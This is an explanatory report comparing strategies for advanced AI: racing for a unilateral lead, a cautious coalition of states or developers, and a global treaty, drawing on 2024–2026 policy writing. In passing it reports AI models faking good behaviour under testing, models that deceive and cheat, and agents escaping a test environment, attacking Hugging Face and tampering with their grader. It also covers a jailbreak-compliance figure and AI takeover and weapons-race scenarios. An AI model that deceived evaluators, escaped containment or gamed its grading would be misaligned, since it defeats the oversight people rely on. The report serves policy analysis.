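# Choosing a strategy for advanced AI: unilateral lead, cautious coalition or global treaty

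## The three strategies and who chooses among them

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and some also aim to build superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A grand strategy for advanced AI is a long-range plan for its arrival that coordinates law, spending, trade, diplomacy and, at the extreme, force. In a unilateral lead, one state tries to build advanced AI first and stay ahead. In a cautious coalition, a group of states or developers accepts common limits and tries to keep outsiders from overtaking it. In a global treaty, every state able to build advanced AI, including the United States and China, signs an agreement to limit or halt its development. Some strategists add a fourth option, in which rivals deter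 one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

The case for choosing a strategy now rests mostly on how fast AI may advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have dropped since, and many people now expect it within a decade. The estimates are shorter because of a feedback loop. AI coding agents already do important work in AI engineering, which produces better systems that speed up the next round, and the loop may spread to chip design and manufacture. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted in the paper, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a government that waits for proof before choosing a strategy might find that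 a rival has already made the choice for it.

None of this is certain. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that superintelligence could come in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power, but he does not assume that it will. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, thought in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

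A second argument for choosing early does not depend on advanced AI arriving soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt, says in the *Summary* of its strategic research that the means of stopping AI development could take years to build, and that control over chips is a promising tool only while the supply chain stays narrow. MIRI has a reason to stress this, but the point also applies to a coalition, which would need chips to be scarce too.

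### What the strategies are meant to prevent

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, judge strategies by four harms.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer correct. For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well, then pursue a different goal once the company puts it in charge of AI research. MIRI notes that current models have faked good behaviour during tests.

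Misuse needs only a capable model and someone willing to do damage with it. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to the Persuasion essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Anyone who stole a copy of Mythos would have the same ability.

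Fear alone could start a war between great powers. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave the rival unable to retaliate after a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such a search. But a government that believes its deterrent is about to fail may attack early in a crisis, even if it is wrong. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr places the danger at the moment when Washington or Beijing thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence.

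Lock-in occurs when a distribution of power or a set of values becomes very hard to change. Barnett and Scher give the example of a stable, global authoritarian regime. A dictator whose AI did the policing and paperwork would no longer depend on soldiers and clerks who may refuse an order.

These harms have to be weighed against the benefits that a halt would delay. If AI would have found a cancer drug in 2032 and a halt pushes the discovery to 2045, patients go without the drug for thirteen years. Barnett and Scher list slow benefits as a drawback of their own preferred plan. MIRI responds that narrow AI for biology and medicine could continue under a halt, which reduces the loss, though nobody knows by how much.

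Measures against one harm can worsen another. For example, concentrating AI in a few hands makes misuse harder but lock-in easier. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore call for both a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful agency and enough stability among competing powers for anyone to create that way of living.

### Three strategies, four questions

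| | Unilateral lead | Cautious coalition | Global treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build? | One state and its developers | Members that accept the common limits | Nobody above an agreed level of capability, or only under joint supervision |
| How fast? | Fast enough to stay first | As fast as the limits allow, while still keeping ahead of outsiders | At a capped pace, or not at all until safety research catches up |
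| What happens to outsiders? | The leader denies them chips, models and know-how | Members hold them back but may offer entry on terms | The parties try to leave none outside and put pressure on holdouts |
| How does it end? | The leader reaches superintelligence first and sets terms for the rest | Members spend their lead on safety and defences, then widen the arrangement | The parties resume development once they are confident that it is safe |

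The unilateral lead has the most official support in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. A year later President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which compares the country's AI task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams. Trump sums up his view as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He speaks of leading and continuing to lead, which leaves the fourth question open. Barnett and Scher supply an ending on behalf of the strategy's advocates, in which the United States uses superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all rivals, then shuts down competing projects and perhaps forces other nations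 into an American-led order.

A coalition is cautious if it sets limits on AI development, whoever its members are. Allies that pool their chips to go faster are pursuing a unilateral lead as a group. Members can also be companies rather than states. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on his industry to slow down, promised outside auditors permanent access to his company's systems and asked competitors to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. Both men run companies at the frontier, the leading edge of AI capability, and if rules bind all the leading companies equally, none of them need lose its position. That is a reason to look at who writes the limits, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

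A global treaty can cap AI development or stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, takes the stricter approach and would delay superintelligence until researchers solve the critical problems of alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what its developers intend. Barnett and Scher think solving them could take decades. The draft starts with a coalition led by the United States and relies on other countries to join as they recognize the risks, so a treaty may begin with fewer parties than it needs. Even then, it differs from a cautious coalition because its founding members would not build superintelligence themselves.

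### What each chooser controls

The US government has the widest set of tools. It controls chip exports, and in 2026 it used the same powers on models. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the administration barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both. Zvi reports that the company had a newer Fable model out by November. The government also sets up reviews of models before release, which have so far been voluntary, and it can finance friendly countries. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an American AI Export Program that ties partner countries' leading AI companies to US technology. The United States can use these tools to start a race for the lead by itself, but it needs other countries to make a global treaty.

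A treaty would also need the signature of China's government. China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined and produces about half of the world's AI researchers, according to The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. The same opinion piece argues that Chinese AI should not be seen as a single state project, because the companies compete fiercely and for commercial reasons. Those companies may have more ambitious aims than the government. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, but Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion in investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes the Alibaba example from critics of a moratorium.

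No allied or middle power can match the United States or China alone, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep a meaningful degree of technological choice. They can open or close their markets, write rules for companies that want to sell there, and join or refuse a coalition. A few host firms that the chip industry cannot do without, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Lately many of these governments have preferred growth to new rules. The Atlantic Council cites the European Union's proposal to delay parts of its AI Act as an example.

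Developers control the models and most of the knowledge about what the models can do, which is why Segal calls developers indispensable partners for states. They can withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or publish it, after which nobody can recall it. They also lobby. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Meta would profit from the measures that accelerate innovation.

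All three strategies depend on chip makers, although the chip makers have no strategy of their own to impose. Training and running advanced AI takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips, and a handful of firms design and manufacture nearly all of the best ones. Whoever directs those firms' sales can deny chips to a rival or enforce a common limit. The firms lose customers under either policy.

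### How other authors divide the field

Other writers have divided the options differently. The earliest of three influential schemes is *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* by Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), which Barnett and Scher name among the works closest to their own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang review three options before proposing a fourth. Hendrycks is a safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time headed Scale AI, a company that sold data to AI developers.

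| | Martin, Bullock and Katzke | Barnett and Scher | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral lead | Strategic Advantage | US National Project | Monopoly |
| Cautious coalition | Partial overlap with Strategic Advantage and Cooperative Development | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Global treaty | Global Moratorium | Off Switch and Halt | Moratorium |
| None of the three | Cooperative Development | Light-Touch; Threat of Sabotage | Hands-off; Multipolar Strategy |

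The table's columns correspond less closely than they appear to. Strategic Advantage covers both the United States acting alone and a group of allied nations racing together, so the label does not imply restraint. A reader who takes it to mean "coalition" will wrongly associate the cautious coalition with the arms race that belongs to the racing one.

Cooperative Development is even harder to place, since it is neither a bid for dominance nor a halt. Its supporters want national and international rules that favour trustworthy developers, and they want those developers to build defences (against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, for instance) before dangerous AI reaches everyone. Like supporters of the coalition, they want lead time. But under their plan many companies and governments share the work and no closed group holds the lead, and they expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually.

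"Off Switch and Halt" combines two steps that a government could choose separately. The Off Switch is the legal, technical and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and a state could help build it without ever agreeing to use it. Under the Multipolar Strategy, states may compete, but they threaten to sabotage any bid for sole dominance.

The empty cells show that two of the three schemes have no category for a group that builds advanced AI under self-imposed limits, although this is roughly what Amodei asked of his industry.

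### Light-Touch, or what happens if nobody chooses

Barnett and Scher use the name Light-Touch for a world in which private companies develop AI with little state intervention. Chief executives and boards decide what to build. The government may help protect models from theft or buy AI for its armed forces, much as it deals with defence contractors, but it does not direct the work. This approach would bring economic benefits quickly, require no new institutions, and provoke China less than a military project would. Having many developers may also spread power more widely, though Barnett and Scher doubt that this would prevent a power grab.

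Barnett and Scher see three ways a Light-Touch world could become stable. One company or country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is the unilateral lead with executives in charge. Defensive technology might become good enough to contain whatever attackers do with AI. Or the United States and China might agree to monitor each other's projects and raise capabilities slowly. All three outcomes require alignment to be fairly easy. The second also requires defence to keep up with attack in every field, including biological weapons, where Barnett and Scher expect attackers to have the advantage. They rate the risks of loss of control and misuse under Light-Touch as high, and the risks of war and lock-in as moderate. These ratings are their own judgements, and both advocate a halt.

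Their May 2025 prediction that governments would not stay out for long has held up better than most. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos came about a year later. Even so, MIRI still described the world of April 2026 as Light-Touch, and American policy has mostly stayed that way since. In September six developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). The force has a 120-day deadline and has told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The companies have promised internal monitoring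 teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a first meeting of an independent oversight board by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

The force's name can mislead because American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, including the kind that people already use to commit fraud. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) shows the same usage at the Justice Department, whose task force is to preserve American leadership and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". So the United States says it is in a race with other countries but leaves most domestic decisions about AI to the companies competing to develop it.

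## The case for a unilateral lead

Advocates of a unilateral lead make four claims: advanced AI will decide which states hold military and economic power; a rival will build it whatever the United States does; that rival's victory would be worse than an American one; and a country can take the time to be careful only if it is far ahead. The case depends on all four. If advanced AI gave nobody lasting power, coming second would be little more than a commercial disappointment. If no rival were going to build it, the United States could stop without losing anything.

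Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first to set out the whole argument, in his June 2024 online essay series Situational Awareness. Critics of racing still treat his version as the one they need to rebut.

### The argument

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers smarter than the best human ones. If a government used it to develop weapons, a century of military progress might take less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as a dug-in defender, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. It still won the ground war in 100 hours because its weapons and sensors were twenty to thirty years ahead. The coalition lost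 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

If AI can do ten years of weapons research in one, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence becomes a lead of twenty or thirty years in weapons, about the size of the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would defeat even a nuclear deterrent. The leader could find submarines, send tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and use robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The same factories would let the leader's economy grow by tens of percent a year.

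But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had built its equipment and trained its soldiers before the war began. A government whose AI has just designed a better missile still has to mass-produce it. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would speed up production and that hacking might cripple an enemy's forces before any factory opened. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing, identifies two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military power must rise suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual rise with their own projects, and the new capabilities must overcome nuclear deterrence.

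The argument that a rival will build advanced AI anyway is mostly about China. Aschenbrenner sums up China's route as "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms." In 2024 Chinese factories could already make chips that were a few generations old but good enough for AI. He estimated that a Huawei chip gave two to three times less performance for the money than its Nvidia equivalent, which a determined state could make up for by spending more. He also thought the essential recipe for a frontier model could be passed on in a one-hour call. He compares China to Google, which looked beaten when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

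He thinks a treaty would not change this, and he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful." When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a state that secretly resumed work could win outright. Every party would know this and fear that another would do it first.

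Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory because an obedient robot army could permanently lock in a dictator's rule. He says he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and free societies can discover and correct their mistakes. He admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend and that they might leave other countries alone, but their treatment of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong makes him unwilling to bet on it. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) similarly describes the rivalry as "a contest between systems of government, not peoples". Both men assume that American democracy would survive winning, although Aschenbrenner says that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it.

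The last claim is that the danger of losing control of AI is itself a reason to get ahead, because a leader can "cash in" part of its lead, as Aschenbrenner puts it, to work on safety. He suggests that it could delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, or use a large share of its compute for alignment research instead of more capable models. A developer that stops for six months is still eighteen months ahead if it had a two-year lead, but four months behind if its lead was only two months.

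This shows that a leader could slow down, not that it would. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Domestic competition is also a problem, because a company that is two years ahead of China but two months ahead of another American company can't stop for six months unless its competitor stops too. This is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the government to take charge.

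### How far Washington has adopted it

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a new Manhattan Project as the first of its ten key recommendations. The goal was "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They asked Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked for a "DX" rating for AI equipment, the highest priority in the defence supply system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

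All twelve commissioners approved the report, but they were voting on 32 recommendations, including some on import duties and biotechnology, so their approval is weak evidence that they had thought carefully about a race. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter essay, notes that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the 800 pages and that the passage reads like an insertion. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence for it "threadbare". According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commissioners thought that the United States was ahead of China in AI models and described the two countries as "neck and neck" only across critical technologies as a whole.

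The Trump administration made winning the AI race its official policy in July 2025. At the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the president calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The plan, as quoted in Asia Times, compares the contest to the space race and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

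That is a different argument from Aschenbrenner's. A country can have the largest AI ecosystem because most of the world buys its chips and models, even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Competition for market share also has no finishing line, unlike the space race. Katzke and Futerman made a similar distinction in December 2024, finding that most people in Washington wanted a general technological advantage over China, which did not require a race to superintelligence. The 2025 plan puts more emphasis on winning, but its stated reason is still closer to wanting a general advantage than to Aschenbrenner's argument.

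Chhabra's December 2025 testimony comes closer to the full argument. Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, urged the senators to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He describes three contests: to build the best models, to get the rest of the world to use American AI, and to put AI to work in the economy and the armed forces. The United States could win the first and still lose the last. China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice as large as America's, he says, and its shipyards have over 200 times the capacity, so it may be better placed to turn powerful AI into weapons.

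Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese developers, since they would hold back its competitors. Chhabra answers that the company put security ahead of near-term profit when it refused to serve firms with majority Chinese ownership. Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. This does not necessarily contradict the testimony, because the safety argument for a large lead is that it lets the leader slow down without being overtaken.

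### Who would build it

The lightest form of the strategy is Light-Touch with a national goal, in which the government removes obstacles for companies and buys the results. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum post, defends this approach by comparing AI to electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but private inventors and companies developed it, and the state remained a customer. The same is true of steel and computing. It also argues that large-scale nationalisation is costly and that a state can keep its secrets and its technological edge without it. However, the comparison with electricity fails if the finished model is itself the weapon, because a spy could steal the weapon by copying the model, which is not possible with a power station.

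A state-directed project would leave the companies in private hands but require them to follow government orders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a possible legal route through the Defense Production Act, under which a president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the supply of essential materials and services. A president might use these powers to reserve so much compute for one project that nobody else could train a frontier model.

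In *IV. The Project* of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects a similar arrangement, with cloud companies, AI developers and the government forming a joint venture much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading developers would merge into it "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. This would still be a unilateral lead, since the aim would be speed.

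He thinks outright nationalisation, with researchers on the military payroll, is possible but unnecessary. He adds that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. By that standard, even his joint venture would be unusually private.

The first argument for involving the state is that companies can't protect their models from theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American developers as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by agents of the Chinese Communist Party, though outsiders can't check this. Aschenbrenner makes the more modest claim that no private company could keep its models safe if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. He also argues that the government should command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence. A chief executive who had one might be able to overthrow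 the government, while courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American military in check.

Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that the government would run an AI project well. The original Manhattan Project started badly. Officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed that their slowness delayed the project by at least a year. If a new project began the same way, the reorganisation could use up the lead it was meant to protect. Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. By the autumn of 2026, the US government had only a voluntary accord and a task force.

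### What a government would do, in order

A push for a unilateral lead would start with chips and electricity. Aschenbrenner thought that the largest training site might eventually need 100 gigawatts, and that American power projects can take a decade to get through permitting and review. Chhabra reports that China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than ten times what the United States added. China also keeps a spare capacity margin of 80 to 100 percent, against about 15 percent on a typical American regional grid. The US government would therefore have to speed up permits as well as give the project priority access to chips. It has begun work on permits with a July 2025 executive order, listed on the official *AI Action Plan* page, to speed them up for data centres.

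Next it would have to protect the models, and do so before the most capable ones exist. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Aschenbrenner would vet researchers heavily, monitor them constantly, move them into secure facilities and limit their freedom to leave. Without such measures, a rival gets the results of research the leader paid for. In June 2024 he warned that the key ideas might leak within 12 to 24 months, so on his timetable these measures should have been in place by the middle of 2026.

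The government would also deny rivals the inputs they need. Chhabra asked the senators to keep advanced chips out of China and to restrict the machines that make them even more tightly. A country can smuggle or stockpile chips, but a full set of chipmaking tools would let it produce its own for years. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad through cloud services, and to restrict their access to American models, which they use to train cheaper imitations. Washington has not followed this advice consistently. Chhabra warned against selling Nvidia's H200-class chips, but Rendall and colleagues note that the government has allowed H200 sales to China under certain conditions.

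For the building stage, Aschenbrenner pictures a few hundred researchers at a secure site overseeing a hundred million AI systems, which would do a decade's worth of AI research in a year. Whoever was in charge would have to make decisions with poor information. In one of his examples, alignment tests look ambiguous and the director is considering a three-month delay, but then learns from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The theft removes the safety margin, however large it was, so much of the safety argument depends on good security.

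Finally, Aschenbrenner would have the government use what it had built, starting with defence. It would harden computer networks and prepare for new biological weapons and for drone attacks on the nuclear deterrent. As soon as it was clear that the United States would win decisively, it would also offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in their affairs. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which American military power ultimately upheld.

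This is the least developed part of the plan. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to do nothing while the United States pulled ahead, then either accept American terms or be forcibly disarmed, with losses that Americans could bear. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least initially. China would also have to trust the promise, even though by the time the United States made the offer, it would be gaining the ability to break its word with little fear of the consequences.

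### Would declaring a race start one?

This case assumes that a rival is already racing. If China is not, an American announcement might persuade it to start, and the United States would have created the danger it wanted to escape. An early critique, *Against Aschenbrenner*, called his account "performative", meaning that he presents it as a description of the world but it makes the danger he describes more likely.

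Rendall and colleagues updated the objection in October 2026. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, or find that China is talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to groups in past arms races that had privileged information and a financial reason to exaggerate foreign threats. Even Washington's own conduct, such as the chip sales, does not suggest that it believes it is in a race for survival. But if the story is widely believed, China may feel compelled to compete.

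The advocates' best reply is that the technology itself, rather than American speeches, will alarm Beijing. Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders, like America's, to take notice as AI automates software engineering, earns enormous revenues and fills trillion-dollar data centres. On this view, the US would gain little by saying less and might lose its head start, so he would plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". Chhabra's testimony offers some support. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session on AI that China must "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative".

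Xi's remarks show that China wants to catch up in AI. They don't show that it is racing to superintelligence, any more than the American plan to have the largest AI ecosystem shows that the United States is. AI has also advanced a great deal in the more than two years since Aschenbrenner made his prediction in June 2024, and Rendall and colleagues still do not see China racing. That counts against his view of what would prompt China to race, or at least of how soon it would. The evidence is not conclusive, because they are judging by public behaviour and a secret programme would give few public signs.

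The reply is effective against anyone who thinks the United States can build superintelligence quietly, without causing alarm. It is weaker against those who would rather nobody built it, because Aschenbrenner expects American progress itself to spur China to act. And even if China is bound to notice eventually, a declared Manhattan Project could make it notice sooner and turn a commercial race into a military one. Advocates accept that risk because they think underestimating China would be worse than provoking it. That judgement rests on two of their original claims: that the winner takes nearly everything, and that a Chinese victory could never be undone.

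## The case for a cautious coalition

A developer with a large lead over China still can't slow down if another American company is close behind. Advocates of a cautious coalition would solve this problem by holding every member to the same limits, so that none fell behind the others by being careful.

The strategy's best-known advocate is Amodei of Anthropic. In 2024 he wanted an alliance that would move fast, but by September 2026 he wanted one that would slow down.

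### How a coalition would work

The members first need to control something outsiders can't do without, and chips are the obvious candidate. As MIRI's Technical Governance Team explains, American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Together, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore cut off most of the world's supply without other countries' help.

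Members would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to outsiders. They have to act together, because a buyer refused by one member will try another. The existing American controls already have gaps. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites a prosecution over the alleged diversion to China of servers worth $2.5 billion. It also cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law does not prevent this because it covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. Anthropic also accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train imitations of American models, which it calls "distillation attacks".

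The next step is to agree on common tests and limits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes independent tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. If all the members used the same tests, a developer would gain nothing by moving to a laxer country.

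The members could then use part of their lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner wants a single leader to do. If tests showed that a new model deceived its supervisors, the members could all stop to find out why. No member could use the delay to overtake the others, because the rule would apply to all of them.

Under the last part of the plan, outside countries that met the coalition's standards would get chips, help with defence and a share of AI's economic benefits, such as faster approval of drugs that AI helped to develop. Amodei would start with democracies and gradually admit countries that have less in common with them. Ideally, he says, the whole world would join. If China and the United States both accepted binding limits, the coalition would become a global treaty, though one that slowed AI rather than halting it.

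### Coalitions of states

Amodei's first version of the coalition, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, was an "entente" of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, scale up AI quickly and delay its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. The plan set no common limits on how members built AI, so the democracies would still have been racing for the lead, but as a group.

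In *Chips for Peace*, which Lawfare published in July 2024, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe had already proposed a more cautious coalition. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also act together to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. Unlike the entente, the coalition would require members to restrain their own developers from the start. The title refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology to other countries.

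Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American developer makes a leap as large as Mythos, China can't match it until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules. In the second, the loopholes remain open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for this gap by putting AI to work faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling it cheaply abroad.

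Anthropic argues that an American lead would help safety because companies skip precautions and governments hesitate to regulate when the race is close. It notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers also found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are evidence that Chinese safeguards are weaker, but they don't show that a close race is the cause, and a longer American lead would not fix those safeguards.

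The paper also covers only half of the cautious coalition strategy. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. These measures would give the coalition a lead, but none of them would slow an American developer or require anyone to use that lead to proceed more cautiously.

Amodei's June essay proposes tests and the power to block a model. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties. But each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and Amodei proposes no penalty for a member that relaxes its rules to get ahead. That is a serious omission, because members need assurance that the others won't undercut them.

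### Coalitions of developers

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

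The signatories wanted a way to slow down if they needed to, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They disagreed about how useful this ability would be. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

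Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an accident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, as the law firm Holland & Knight recounts in *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and they tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved the same way could take over the entire internet.

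Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as how the finished models behave. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
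2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Holland & Knight gives the examples of caps on training compute, limits on using AI to improve AI, and checkpoints that a model with a dangerous capability must pass before work on it continues.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four levels of agreement with China, which run from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

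The United States would keep restricting China's access to chips throughout. The companies can't do this themselves, so even a coalition of developers depends on a government to hold outsiders back.

Other company heads endorsed parts of the plan. Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI on similar terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would not slow frontier development, since a company could still use its unreleased model to build the next one. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a variation of the plan. President Trump rejected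 the idea.

By the end of November 2026, the first step had progressed furthest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the voluntary White House accord recommends similar steps to other companies. Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access the companies promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

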